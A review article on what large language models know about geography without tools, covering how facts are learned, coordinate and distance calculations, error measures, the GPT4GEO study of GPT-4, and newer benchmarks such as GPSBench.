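# Factual geographic knowledge in large language models without plugins or internet access

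## What does it mean for a model to know geography without looking anything up?

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly calculating which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next and adding it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models and can answer many questions about real places, including the capital of a country, the height of a mountain and the approximate coordinates of a city. A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers set during training. Its *parametric knowledge* is what it can answer from those weights alone, with no search, tools or supplied documents. Researchers measure this knowledge with a *closed-book test*, in which the model sees only the question.

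The idea that a model can know facts without looking them up is older than chatbots. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, uses *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* as its representative early study. That paper tested models that had not been built to answer questions. On one set of facts, the best of them, BERT-large, ranked the right answer first 10.5% of the time, compared with 7.6% for a conventional system that extracts facts from text. Roberts, Das and colleagues (2023) later did a broad study of geographic knowledge, *GPT4GEO*, in which they questioned GPT-4 without plugins or internet access.

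### How facts get from text into the weights

A language model learns geographic facts by predicting text, rather than having them entered as records. During training, it predicts the next word in an enormous number of texts, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word slightly more probable. If thousands of those texts place Berlin in Germany, encoding that association in the weights improves the model's predictions. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes everything a model knows as "statistical associations between tokens", where tokens are the words and fragments that the model reads and writes.

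In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, including a birthplace and a current city. The model first learned which values were common overall. Its performance then plateaued at exactly the level of an ideal guesser who knows the overall frequencies but nothing about any individual. It began to connect particular people with particular cities only after this plateau. The plateau lasted longer when there were more people, and the people who appeared least often held back the last phase of learning.

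The researchers tested the model on sentence patterns it had never seen for the person in question, so memorising sentences did not help. In their example, knowing that Paris is France's capital is knowledge, while reproducing one exact sentence about it is memorisation. They also found that as soon as the model acquired facts about people in its training data, it started making overconfident predictions about people who were not in it. If real models behave the same way, the same process produces both the correct coordinates of a capital and the confident, wrong coordinates of an obscure village. This is plausible, but it extrapolates from a small model and artificial data.

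An experiment with anonymised text shows that a model's factual knowledge depends on the wording of its training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on ordinary text with models trained on text with the identifying names removed. On LAMA, a standard collection of factual questions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 34.7% closed-book after ordinary training and 3.9% after training on anonymised text. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a model both learns and forgets facts throughout training.

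A model can hold a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested whether models could supply each one when given the original passage, cut off just before the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 did so for 95–98% of the facts. When asked ordinary questions about the same facts and made to answer without any intermediate reasoning, these models failed on 25–33%. Failures were most common for rare facts and for questions that reversed the direction of the source text. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises related work on this asymmetry, which found that further training on "A is B" does not teach a model that "B is A".

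### Answers with tools, and why anyone tests without them

Most products no longer rely on the weights alone. In October 2025, *Grounding with Google Maps* (Harrison and Fortin, 2025) announced a tool that lets developers connect Google's Gemini models to data on more than 250 million places. According to Google's documentation, the model detects when a question has a geographic element, such as where to find coffee nearby, and calls the tool, with the user's coordinates if the app supplies them. The service searches Google Maps for places, addresses, reviews or opening hours, and the model uses the results to write its answer, with links to the sources.

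Web search works in much the same way, but with web pages instead of map entries. With code, the model instead writes a short program, for instance to calculate a distance, and a computer runs it. This prevents arithmetic mistakes, but the result will still be wrong if the model put a wrong coordinate into the program.

The closed-book case is worth studying because many uses of language models don't send every question about a place to a map server. For an app that does, a closed-book score is of limited interest.

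Some models have no internet connection, or their users don't want one. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026), a test of how well models handle coordinates, gives offline use, privacy and the need for fast replies as reasons for testing without tools. Apple (2025) described a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on devices such as phones, and warned that it is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge"; developers who want such knowledge can attach their own tools. By 2026 Apple had added an on-device model with 20 billion parameters. Even where a connection exists, the tool may be off, as Google's map tool is by default.

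Models with a search tool also often answer without using it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. In real ChatGPT conversations that volunteers donated to the study, about 6% of replies involved a search, a share that has been rising, though many of the other replies presumably needed no facts. Travel questions led to searches more often than health questions did. Models are fairly good at judging when they can skip a search, since the prompts they answered without searching got the best marks. But when *Look It Up* (2025) tested models on questions that required current information, GPT-5-mini still answered one in eight without searching.

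Searching doesn't always improve a model's answers. Amani and colleagues had a model grade factual accuracy on a scale up to 5, and compared scores with and without search on the prompts where each model had chosen to search. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's score from 2.81 to 3.50 but slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's, from 3.41 to 3.29.

The last reason to test a model without tools is that its errors are easier to diagnose. When a model with tools gets a place wrong, the fault may lie in the search terms, the page it found, its reading of the page, or its own memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) points out that without tools, retrieval can no longer explain a correct answer. Truong and colleagues point out that tools can also mask biases in the training data. A model that knows France well and Chad badly will look equally competent in both as long as a map service supplies the answers.

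### Places as numbers

*Latitude* is how far north or south of the equator a point lies, from 0° at the equator to 90° at the poles. *Longitude* is how far east or west of a reference line through Greenwich, London, it lies, up to 180° each way. Paris is at about 48.86° N, 2.35° E and Berlin at 52.52° N, 13.40° E. In the decimal notation that most tests use, southern latitudes and western longitudes are negative.

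One degree of latitude is about 111 km everywhere, because the Earth's circumference of roughly 40,000 km divides into 360 degrees. A model that gets a city's latitude wrong by 0.1° therefore misplaces it by about 11 km. A degree of longitude is 111 km multiplied by the cosine of the latitude, so it shrinks towards the poles and is 73 km at Paris.

A *gazetteer* is a database of place names with coordinates and other attributes. Studies in this field repeatedly use GeoNames, from which Truong and colleagues took 32,709 cities of more than 15,000 people, each with its country, population and alternative spellings. *Geocoding* turns a place name into coordinates, and *reverse geocoding* turns coordinates into a place name. A gazetteer can use the same record for both, but for a language model they are separate tasks, and models' trouble with reversed facts is a reason to expect different results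 on the two.

A gazetteer can also oversimplify places by reducing them to points. Mai, Janowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Geographic Question Answering*, asked Google how far China is from Russia and got the distance between two points. The correct answer is zero, since the countries share a border. The same wording works for Paris and Beijing because the cities are small compared with the distance between them.

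Distances raise a further difficulty. A text may well state where a town is, but the cities in that GeoNames list form about 535 million pairs, and no collection of text states the distance for all of them. For most pairs a model has to estimate or calculate. The standard calculation is the haversine formula for *great-circle distance*, the shortest distance between two points over the surface of a sphere. With latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, differences in latitude and longitude Δφ and Δλ, and an Earth radius R of 6,371 km:

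$$d = 2R \arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\left(\frac{\Delta\varphi}{2}\right) + \cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\sin^2\left(\frac{\Delta\lambda}{2}\right)}$$

From Paris to Berlin, Δφ is 3.66° and Δλ is 11.05°.

- The first term is sin²(1.83°) = 0.00102.
- The second is 0.6579 × 0.6085 × sin²(5.525°) = 0.00371.
- They add up to 0.00473, whose square root is 0.0688. The arcsine of that, in radians, is again about 0.0688.
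- Multiplying by 2 × 6,371 km gives 877 km.

The distance can be checked with the rule that one degree of latitude is about 111 km. Berlin lies 3.66 × 111 = 406 km further north and about 777 km further east, using the length of a degree of longitude halfway between the two cities. The Pythagorean theorem then also gives 877 km. This flat-map method is accurate at this range but not across oceans. The haversine formula treats the Earth as a perfect sphere, which introduces an error of up to about 0.5% on most distances.

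Direction has a formula too. The *bearing* is the compass angle at which one sets out, counted clockwise from north:

$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}\left(\sin\Delta\lambda\cos\varphi_2,\ \cos\varphi_1\sin\varphi_2 - \sin\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\cos\Delta\lambda\right)$$

Here atan2 is the version of the arctangent that keeps track of the quadrant. The initial bearing from Paris to Berlin is 58°, or north-east. The initial bearing back is 247°, rather than 58° + 180° = 238°, because the compass angle changes along a great circle.

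### Two kinds of question

A *templated probe* is a test question that researchers make by inserting names from a database into a fixed sentence, such as "What is the cardinal direction from Mikkeli to Sosnovka?" from GPSBench. A *realistic query* is a question that a user typed, or one written to resemble it. The largest public collection of user-typed queries contains 1.01 million queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine. *Much of Geospatial Web Search Is Beyond Traditional GIS* (2026) uses this collection but notes that the queries predate 2018, come mostly from English-speaking North America, and are web searches, which people may word differently from chatbot messages.

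*Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses templates alongside realistic questions because a fixed sentence separates the difficulty of remembering a fact from the difficulty of understanding the question. Templates also make it easy to produce thousands of questions with answers that a program can check. However, they specify details that a user would leave open. Someone who asks how far Berlin is from Paris, for example, doesn't say which kind of distance they mean, and may well want the distance by road.

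### Measuring how wrong an answer is

The natural measure for a location is *distance error*, the distance in kilometres between the model's answer and the true location, calculated with the haversine formula. Neither the mean nor the median error is enough to describe a model on its own. If nine out of ten answers miss by 5 km and one misses by 2,000 km, the mean error is about 205 km and the median is 5 km.

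For a quantity such as the distance between two cities, researchers usually report *relative error*, which is the absolute error as a percentage of the true value. If a model puts Paris and Berlin 921 km apart, it is 44 km out, a relative error of 5%. Percentages allow errors on short and long distances to be compared, but they can mislead. As Truong and colleagues observe, a 5% error is 5 km on a journey of 100 km and 500 km on one of 10,000 km. An error of 5 km could put a walker in the wrong village. An error of 500 km hardly matters when estimating a flight time, but would make the answer useless for finding an airport. An underestimate can also never be more than 100% wrong, while an overestimate has no upper limit. Relative error is undefined for the distance between China and Russia, because they share a border and the true distance is zero.

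*Accuracy within a tolerance* counts an answer as right if it is close enough to the truth. GPSBench allows an error of 5 km or 5%, whichever is larger, for distances and ±5° for bearings. This gives a simple percentage but ignores the size of the misses, so answers that are 6% off and 600% off both count as failures.

All of these depend on which questions the model answered. The *answer rate* is the share that it answers instead of declining or failing to reply. Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGlobeQA*, a large test of geographic reasoning, keep the two apart with a simple identity: the share of all questions answered correctly equals the answer rate times the accuracy on the questions answered. In their closed-book condition the model Gemma-3-27B answered 96.5% of questions and got 17.3% of those right, for 16.7% overall. The model gpt-oss-120B answered only 24.1% but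 got 51.6% of those right, for 12.4% overall. By the total Gemma is the better model, yet anyone holding an actual answer should prefer it to have come from the other one. (Both totals are poor. Always giving the commonest answer for each type of question would have scored 28.8%.)

### What "reliable" can mean

People who ask whether a model's geography is reliable may mean any of four things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

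**Correct on average.** This is what a headline score reports. It depends heavily on the mix of questions.

Knowing geography includes being correct about every kind of place, which an average score may not show. Suppose a test has 900 questions about large cities and 100 about villages, and a model gets 95% of the city questions and 15% of the village questions right. Its average is 87%, even though it gets most village questions wrong. Test designers can address this by choosing places deliberately. Böckling and colleagues, for example, divided places into twelve groups by national income and population density, and drew questions from each.

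If a model knows a fact, its answers should stay correct when someone rewords or repeats the question. Calderon and colleagues build this into their definition of knowing. They ask about each fact in four ways, two in the direction of the source text and two in reverse, and collect eight responses to each question. They count the fact as known only if most of the gradable responses to each of the four questions are correct. A test that asks one question per fact can't show whether a model meets this demanding standard.

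**A model that knows geography should also admit when it doesn't know an answer.** *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) proposes that a model should answer if some document in its training data directly contains the information, and otherwise say "I don't know". This rule suits capitals and populations. It fits distances less well, because a model may be able to work out a distance that no document states, and the rule deliberately does not cover such derivations. For distances, it might be fair to expect an approximate figure, labelled as approximate. Scoring must also penalize refusals, or a model that refused everything would look perfectly honest. Böckling and colleagues therefore count how often a model refuses questions that do have an answer, and separately how often it rejects questions that rest on a false premise, such as one about a type of place that the region does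 not contain.

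## What did GPT-4 know about the world's geography in 2023?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By the end of May, Roberts and colleagues had written a broad profile of what it knew about real places, which they later presented at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. GPT-4 is long out of date, so their results don't show what a current model can do. But GPT-4 was precise on some facts and far off on others, and later researchers set out to explain this pattern.

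### How the tests worked

The researchers tested GPT-4 without plugins or internet access, through the ChatGPT website and OpenAI's developer interfaces, with the default settings. In most experiments they sent one prompt and scored the one reply. A typical prompt named many countries and asked for their populations in a given year, as a list that a program could read. Prompts about distance asked about forty pairs of cities at a time. The researchers took the true values from published databases, or from Google Maps for travel routes.

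Asking for bare lists saves a lot of work but affects what the test measures. The distance prompt asked for "the distances only", which left GPT-4 no room to write down two sets of coordinates and calculate, so the test recorded its immediate guesses. The format also gave GPT-4 no easy way to leave a gap, and the researchers repeated the prompt when it returned the wrong number of distances. These experiments can't show whether GPT-4 would have answered that it didn't know if a prompt had invited it to. OpenAI's own *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) warns that the model can be "confidently wrong in its predictions".

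### Countries and mountains

Each question in the first tests required a single number about a country or mountain. The error here is the mean relative error across all items in a test.

| Quantity | Mean relative error | Largest errors |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the 300 tallest mountains | 0.07% | one of about 4% |
| Life expectancy by country, 2020 | under 2% | just over 10% |
| Land area by country | about 3% | over 20% for six countries |
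| Population by country, 2021 | 3.61% | much larger for less populated countries |
| CO2 emissions per head by country, 2019 | over 20% | over 150% for two countries |

GPT-4's mountain elevations were remarkably accurate. The average error of 0.07% is about 5 m on a 7,200 m peak, and a single 4% error accounts for almost a fifth of that average.

These percentages are hard to compare because some quantities are much easier to guess than others. National life expectancies mostly lie between the mid-fifties and the mid-eighties. Answering 73 years for every country would give an average error of less than 10%, so GPT-4's error of just under 2% is good, but even a constant guess would be fairly close. The 300 tallest mountains are also similar in height, and answering 7,200 m for all of them would be only a few per cent out, though GPT-4 did far better. Populations range from about ten thousand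 to more than a billion, so no single guess is close to most of them. The 3.61% error for population is therefore stronger evidence of knowledge than the lower error for life expectancy.

The population result was similar when other researchers asked differently. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models from 2023, including GPT-4, with questions based on World Bank statistics. Each question covered one country and followed a worked example. The lowest average population error for any model was 3.6%. The paper divides each error by the larger of the model's figure and the true figure, rather than always by the true figure, but this makes little difference when errors are small.

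GPT-4 did much worse on CO2 emissions partly because they change more from year to year. Moayeri and colleagues compared figures for 2019 with the average of those available for 2020 to 2022, and found a difference of about 9% for emissions per head and 2.5% for population. A model that remembered a correct figure from the wrong year would therefore have a larger error on emissions. Organisations also measure some of these statistics differently. This can account for some of the 20% error, but not for errors above 150%. Errors that large are easier to make where emissions are tiny. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes per head and the model answers 0.25, the relative error is 150%, although both numbers correctly describe a country that emits almost nothing.

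GPT-4's age matters less here than one might expect, because the questions were about 2019, 2020 and 2021. *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that most of the model's training data ended in September 2021, so published figures for those years, or at least projections, could have been in the training text.

### Putting settlements on the map

To test GPT-4's knowledge of locations, Roberts and colleagues chose the 30 most populated and the 30 least populated settlements in a database, plus 100 with populations in between. They gave GPT-4 the names, asked for latitude and longitude, and measured how far each answer was from the true position. Accuracy clearly fell as settlements got smaller. The worst answer was off by about 4,000 km.

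An error that large can have several causes. GPT-4 may have had no information about the place and produced a plausible position. It may have confused the place with another of the same name. Or it may have written the number incorrectly. Without the minus sign on its longitude, Las Palmas in the Canary Islands would move about 3,000 km east, into the Libyan desert. Moayeri and colleagues noticed this problem with numerical answers in general, where a small difference in the text can make a large difference in value. One answer in their test was wrong by almost exactly a factor of ten.

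The researchers then reversed the task, supplying coordinates and asking for the settlement. GPT-4 gave the wrong name in most cases. This is consistent with the difficulty models have in recalling facts in reverse. An article about a town usually starts with its name and gives the coordinates as a detail, and hardly any text starts with coordinates and then gives the name. The reverse task is also stricter, because coordinates that are 5 km out count as a small error, while the name of a neighbouring village counts as a wrong answer. Later tests of newer models use many more places and finer measures.

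### Distances between cities

The distance test is the most detailed in the study. Roberts and colleagues took cities from GeoNames, sorted them by continent and population, and drew 40 pairs for each group. The table gives the average relative error as a percentage. A ± value is the standard deviation over five runs, and an asterisk marks results for which they had to change the prompt.

| Continent | Under 20,000 people | Under 100,000 | Under 500,000 | Over 500,000 |
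|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 17.2* | 19.3 | 12.4 ± 0.8* | 14.2 |
| North America | 51.0 | 51.7 | 11.1 ± 0.7 | 12.6 |
| South America | 32.0 | 44.5 | 28.6 ± 6.8* | 20.4 |
| Asia | 33.7 | 27.3 | 24.8 ± 2.2 | 18.3 |
| Africa | 33.4 | 25.9 | 23.5 ± 1.5 | 18.3 |
| Oceania | 21.1* | 25.7* | 12.4 ± 2.9* | 0.6* |

The researchers called this performance "mediocre", which seems fair. An error of 14.2% on the 877 km from Paris to Berlin would be about 125 km. An estimate that far off can still distinguish a short trip from a long one, but it isn't accurate enough for planning a drive.

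GPT-4's error was generally lower for larger cities, though it fell less smoothly with size than in the location test. A simple average of the six continents gives an error of 31% for the smallest cities, 32% for the next group, 19% for the third and 14% for the largest. About three quarters of the improvement came at around 100,000 people. The error fell at every step only in Asia and Africa.

The study's second sample of European cities is a reason not to read much into any single cell of the table. In this sample, apparently of cities with more than 100,000 people, the average error was 22.8% (± 3.5), compared with 12.4% and 14.2% in the table. That difference of nine or ten percentage points is larger than the gap between any two continents in the last column, excluding Oceania. The ± values don't reflect this variation, because repeated runs measure the randomness in GPT-4's replies,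 not the effect of choosing different cities. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of cities influences the error substantially.

A single bad answer can also distort an average over 40 pairs. If two towns are 50 km apart and the model's answer is 550 km, the relative error is 1,000%, which adds 25 percentage points to the group's average. Two or three such pairs could produce the 51% average for small North American cities.

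The prompt is a plausible source of such errors because it identified each city only by name and country. Springfield in Ohio and Springfield in Oregon each have about 60,000 people and are more than 3,000 km apart. "Springfield (United States)" could mean either, and a model that picked the wrong one would get a very poor score even if it could locate both cities correctly. The averages don't show whether this happened often enough to matter, but the United States has an unusual number of repeated town names, and North America has the two worst results in the table.

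GPT-4's best result was 0.6%, for the large cities of Oceania, probably because there are so few of them. Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Perth, Adelaide and Auckland form only 15 pairs, and guidebooks and travel websites often print the distances between them. GPT-4 may have memorized these distances, whereas it had to estimate most others.

The researchers also shuffled the true distances in their second European sample, so that each pair of cities received another pair's distance. This gave an average error of 152%, compared with GPT-4's 22.8%, so GPT-4's answers did reflect some information about where these particular cities are. However, shuffling is an easy baseline to beat, because relative error has no upper limit for overestimates. If one pair is 200 km apart and another 2,000 km, swapping their distances produces errors of 900% and 90%. A program that answered "0 km" to every question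 would have an error of exactly 100%, which is better than the shuffled answers. Compared with that 100%, GPT-4's 51% error for small North American cities is not very impressive.

### Outlines, elevations and journeys

The remaining experiments were mostly qualitative, with the researchers comparing GPT-4's output to a map or a list. The topics included official languages, supply chains, wildlife ranges and the map of the Hong Kong metro.

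In a test of its knowledge of shapes, GPT-4 had to give about 50 coordinates, in clockwise order, along the outline of a country, lake, river or continent. The points were generally in the right part of the world and somewhat resembled the real outline, but the shape was often wrong and the line crossed itself. The outline of Africa was poor every time. Australia's improved a good deal over six rounds of feedback, but the improved version is weaker evidence about GPT-4's own knowledge, because a person who points out errors in a map gives the model information.

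To test GPT-4's knowledge of elevations, the researchers drew three straight lines across the Alps and northern Italy and asked it three times for the elevation at ten evenly spaced points along each. They compared the answers with a European Space Agency elevation model. They judged that GPT-4 had "a good sense of the elevation" in the region but was not very accurate.

GPT-4 did better on facts that come as lists of names. When asked which countries have at least three official languages, it missed only Rwanda from Wikipedia's list. It also added several countries that weren't on the list. Some of these were defensible, such as India, which has two official languages at the national level and many more in its states.

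GPT-4 was also better at the general picture than the details on travel questions. It produced a train journey from Serbia to Dublin that the researchers considered realistic, although a traveller would need a ferry to cross the Irish Sea. Its London bus journeys roughly followed official routes, but it got the exact bus numbers and stops wrong. The researchers suggest that bus routes may change more often than railways and airports do. Another possible reason is that bus numbers are arbitrary, so a model can work out a sensible route between two districts from their locations, but not the number of the bus.

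GPT-4 also had to work out where a traveller had ended up from descriptions that gave the means of transport, direction and duration of each leg but didn't name the stops. It correctly followed one journey from Cambridge through London and Paris to Manhattan and on to Liberty Island. This task is harder to solve by recalling a known route, but these places are all very famous, and a traveller who flies west from Paris for several hours is quite likely to be going to New York.

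### Why the height of a mountain is easier than the height of a field

Roberts and colleagues observed that errors grew when the information was "perhaps not directly seen during training and interpolation is needed". Interpolation means estimating an unknown value from known ones nearby. Two of their experiments, both of which asked for height above sea level, illustrate this. GPT-4 was almost perfect on the 300 tallest mountains, but it captured only the rough pattern of heights at points along a line through the Alps.

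The height of a famous mountain appears in encyclopedias, lists and news stories, nearly always as the same number, so training repeatedly pushes the weights towards those digits. One of the Alpine test points was 45.33333° N, 11.23333° E, on the plain south-east of Verona. Its elevation is unlikely to appear in any text. A model that has learned that Verona is at about 60 m and that the land to the south-east is flat can still combine these facts to do better than a random guess, but the result will be approximate.

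Most distances between small cities are like the spot near Verona. A few, such as Sydney to Melbourne, are like the mountain.

Appearing in tables isn't enough, however. GPT-4 was off by more than 20% on emissions per head, which many tables list. This may be because those tables give different values for each year, and often for each organisation, so training pulls the weights towards several numbers at once. Land area is an intermediate case. It hardly changes, but sources differ on whether to include lakes and rivers, without which Canada is about 9% smaller. If this explanation is right, a model is precise about a fact when many texts give the same value for it. That fits all five rows of the first table, though five rows are weak evidence.

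Other research supports the distinction between a remembered record and a learned pattern. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on public data tables. For every table freely available online, both models could continue the opening rows word for word. GPT-4 could also complete rows from the middle of four of these tables, including the *Titanic* passenger list.

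Neither model could complete rows from the middle of a table of California housing, which includes the latitude and longitude of each district. But when Bordt and colleagues asked for sample rows, the columns were related in much the same way as in the real data, so the models had learned the table's general patterns. GPT-3.5, for example, gave a position of 37.68° N, 122.12° W and labelled it "near bay", and that point is close to San Francisco Bay.

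GPT-4's geographic answers could come from a mixture of memorisation and reasoning, and Roberts and colleagues accept that they can't separate the two. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so nobody outside the company could check which distances or routes were in it. The high score on mountains looks like memorisation, because reasoning alone can't produce the height of a peak to within 5 m. A correct train journey, though, could be copied from a travel forum post or put together from a dozen separate facts.

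A model may be unable to use a text even if it was in the training data. *Measuring Geographic Diversity of Foundation Models with a Natural Language--based Geo-guessing Experiment* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 had to name places from encyclopedia summaries with the names blanked out. The summaries came from DBpedia, a public database that may well have been in its training data. GPT-4 recognised the Gulf of Thailand, for instance, but the researchers concluded that its knowledge of valleys, bays, seas and World Heritage Sites was insufficient.

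### Small samples, changing prompts and a model that no longer exists

The study covers many topics with few examples of each, such as 160 settlements, 40 city pairs per group and three lines through one mountain range. By comparison, GPSBench, built by Truong and colleagues, has 57,800 questions about more than 18,000 locations. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and explained that the possible combinations of places and questions soon become unmanageable. But some of their conclusions need larger samples than they had. For example, they found no consistent difference between continents, whereas Moayeri and colleagues, who tested 20 models on 11 statistics, found errors about one and a half times as high for sub-Saharan Africa as for North America.

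The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. Roberts and colleagues found that identical prompts led to slightly different answers and that different prompts led to very different ones, including in the elevation test. Most of their results rest on a single wording, so each reflects both the prompt and GPT-4's knowledge. A better prompt might have drawn out more knowledge. An ordinary user, who doesn't ask for Python lists and can't check the reply against a database, might have got worse answers than the researchers did.

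During the study, ChatGPT became less likely to give distances when asked, possibly because OpenAI had updated it, and the researchers had to rephrase their question. This affected seven of the 24 results in the distance table, including all four for Oceania. The results for Oceania and Africa therefore differ in the prompt used, and perhaps in the model version, as well as in the continent.

Updates of this kind could make a large difference. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, one from before the geography study and one from after it. Accuracy on questions about whether a number is prime dropped from 84% to 51%. The June version was also less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys. None of these questions was about geography, so the size of the drop doesn't apply there, but GPT-4's results in 2023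 clearly depended on which month's version was tested.

Fixing the version would not have made the answers exactly repeatable either. Language models normally choose each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most probable word and so give the same reply every time. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) showed that replies to programming tasks could still vary at that setting, and listed several suspected causes, including rounding in the hardware's arithmetic. The geography tests used the default settings, which allow more variation than a temperature of zero.

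Researchers can no longer rerun these tests on the original model. *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, a help page from the automation software company Make, lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4 among the models OpenAI was to withdraw on that date. Make's customers who had built something on that version would automatically get GPT-4.1, though the menu might still show the old name.

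## How precisely can newer models say where a place is?

Models from 2025 can usually name the country that a pair of coordinates falls in, but they rarely name the right town. Most of the evidence comes from GPSBench, a large test that Truong and colleagues published in February 2026. They tested reverse geocoding, which means naming the place at given coordinates. Tests of the opposite task, giving the coordinates of a named place, are older or much smaller.

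### From a name to coordinates

In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, published the same year as the GPT-4 study, Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023) asked openly released models for the coordinates of 3,527 cities with more than 100,000 people. They gave two of these models, Meta's OPT and LLaMA, the start of a sentence to complete, such as "The geo-coordinates of Kathmandu are". In some runs, three completed sentences about other cities came first as examples. The table shows mean distance errors for the 13-billion-parameter versions, with the answer rate in brackets.

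| Model | Start of the sentence | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | "The geo-coordinates of …" | 864 km (89%) | 1,069 km (99%) |
| LLaMA | "The latitude and longitude of …" | 386 km (31%) | 1,634 km (99%) |
| OPT | "The geo-coordinates of …" | 2,452 km (18%) | 6,830 km (98%) |
| OPT | "The latitude and longitude of …" | 2,780 km (22%) | 6,052 km (98%) |

LLaMA's error of 386 km is the lowest, but it covers only the 31% of cities for which the model produced usable coordinates. In one failure, it continued a sentence about Lobito's latitude and longitude with the fact that Lobito is in Angola. With three examples to copy, LLaMA answered for 99% of cities and its error rose to 1,634 km. Bhandari and colleagues suspect that examples almost force a model to answer for cities whose coordinates it has never seen. If the examples left LLaMA's other answers unchanged, its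 answers for the added cities were off by about 2,200 km on average.

As in the GPT-4 study, some of the error may come from cities that share a name, because the prompts didn't even give the country. When the researchers had LLaMA complete "Albany is near" many times without naming a state, the answers clustered around both Albany in New York and Albany in California. When the prompt included New York, almost all the answers were near the one in New York.

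Omitting a minus sign from a coordinate, which would put Las Palmas in Libya, can also inflate a model's average error. *Coordinates from Context* (2025), a study of how well models turn complex descriptions of places into coordinates, counts these mistakes in samples of 100 answers. A 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family made 15, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model made three, and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model made none. Larger models may therefore have lower average errors partly because they write numbers more reliably.

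Counting answers within a set distance of the true point avoids this problem. *GeoBenchLLM* (Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues, 2026) did this with 87 questions from a collection about the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Greece. The share of correct answers rose with model size, from 1% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 39% for one with 8 billion and 72% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. All three models date from 2025. Letting the 8-billion-parameter model reason before answering raised its score only to 43%, a difference of three or four questions.

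### How GPSBench works

GPSBench has 57,800 questions in 17 tasks. Truong and colleagues built most of them automatically from GeoNames and kept 30% for testing and the rest for training and tuning models. Nine tasks need only calculation, because the question includes every coordinate. Examples are finding the distance between two points, the area of a polygon and the position of a point partway along a route. The other eight need knowledge of the world, such as naming the city at a given point or sorting cities by continent.

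The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Mistral, all released in 2025. They mostly kept the models' separate reasoning step off or at a low setting, though any model could write out a calculation in its reply. More reasoning might have produced better scores, at least on the calculation tasks.

On average, the models scored 67.7% on the knowledge tasks and 57.8% on the calculation tasks. The tasks within each group differ too much for these averages to support the researchers' conclusion that models are generally more reliable at real-world geography than at geometry. In one knowledge task, the model gets a pair of coordinates and four cities with the same name, and picks the city at that position. The mean score was 99.5%, because a rough idea of where each country or region lies is usually enough. When the models had to name a city without a list, the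 mean score was 7.3%.

### From coordinates to a city

Truong and colleagues call this harder task *place association*. A typical prompt is "What city is located at coordinates 48.8566, 2.3522?", and the answer is Paris. They accepted any spelling in GeoNames and also recorded whether the answer was in the right province and country. These are the results for nine of the 14 models.

| Model | Right city | Right province | Right country |
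|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0% | 72.9% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.1% | 69.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% | 61.7% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.9% | 61.2% | 81.1% |
| Mistral Large | 10.6% | 60.0% | 91.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 48.9% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.8% | 52.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.5% | 44.4% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 26.4% | 59.4% |

(The paper's task-by-task results swap the city figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, but its more detailed results agree with the ones above.)

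Across all 14 models, accuracy ranged from 59% to 97% for the country, 26% to 73% for the province and 1% to 23% for the city. City accuracy also varied by region, from 14.7% in North America to 2.6% in South Asia. When a model named the wrong city, it still had the right country about 80% of the time.

Truong and colleagues found that models often answered with a larger city near the correct one. Given the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti in Nigeria, for example, GPT-4.1 answered Akure, a state capital about 35 km away. They gave no credit for these near misses, so the city scores understate how much the models know and cannot be converted into an error in kilometres.

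GeoNames makes the task even stricter, because its cities include places that most people would consider part of a larger city. GPSBench counts Wimbledon and the Chicago neighbourhood of West Englewood as cities. One question gives the coordinates of Canidelo, which is less than 5 km from the centre of Porto. The answer "Porto" would score zero, although it would satisfy many users.

The country scores can overstate a model's precision, because an answer in the right country may still be off by thousands of kilometres in Russia or the United States, though hardly at all in Luxembourg.

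### Have the models memorised the coordinates?

A model could name the city at 48.8566, 2.3522 just because it had memorised that string of digits next to the word "Paris". To test for this, Truong and colleagues shifted coordinates by random amounts, using six levels of noise from zero to a standard deviation of 1 km. If the models relied on exact strings, changing the last digits should have lowered their accuracy. But accuracy hardly changed between the unaltered coordinates and those with the most noise, going from 7.4% to 7.0% for cities and staying at about 81% for countries.

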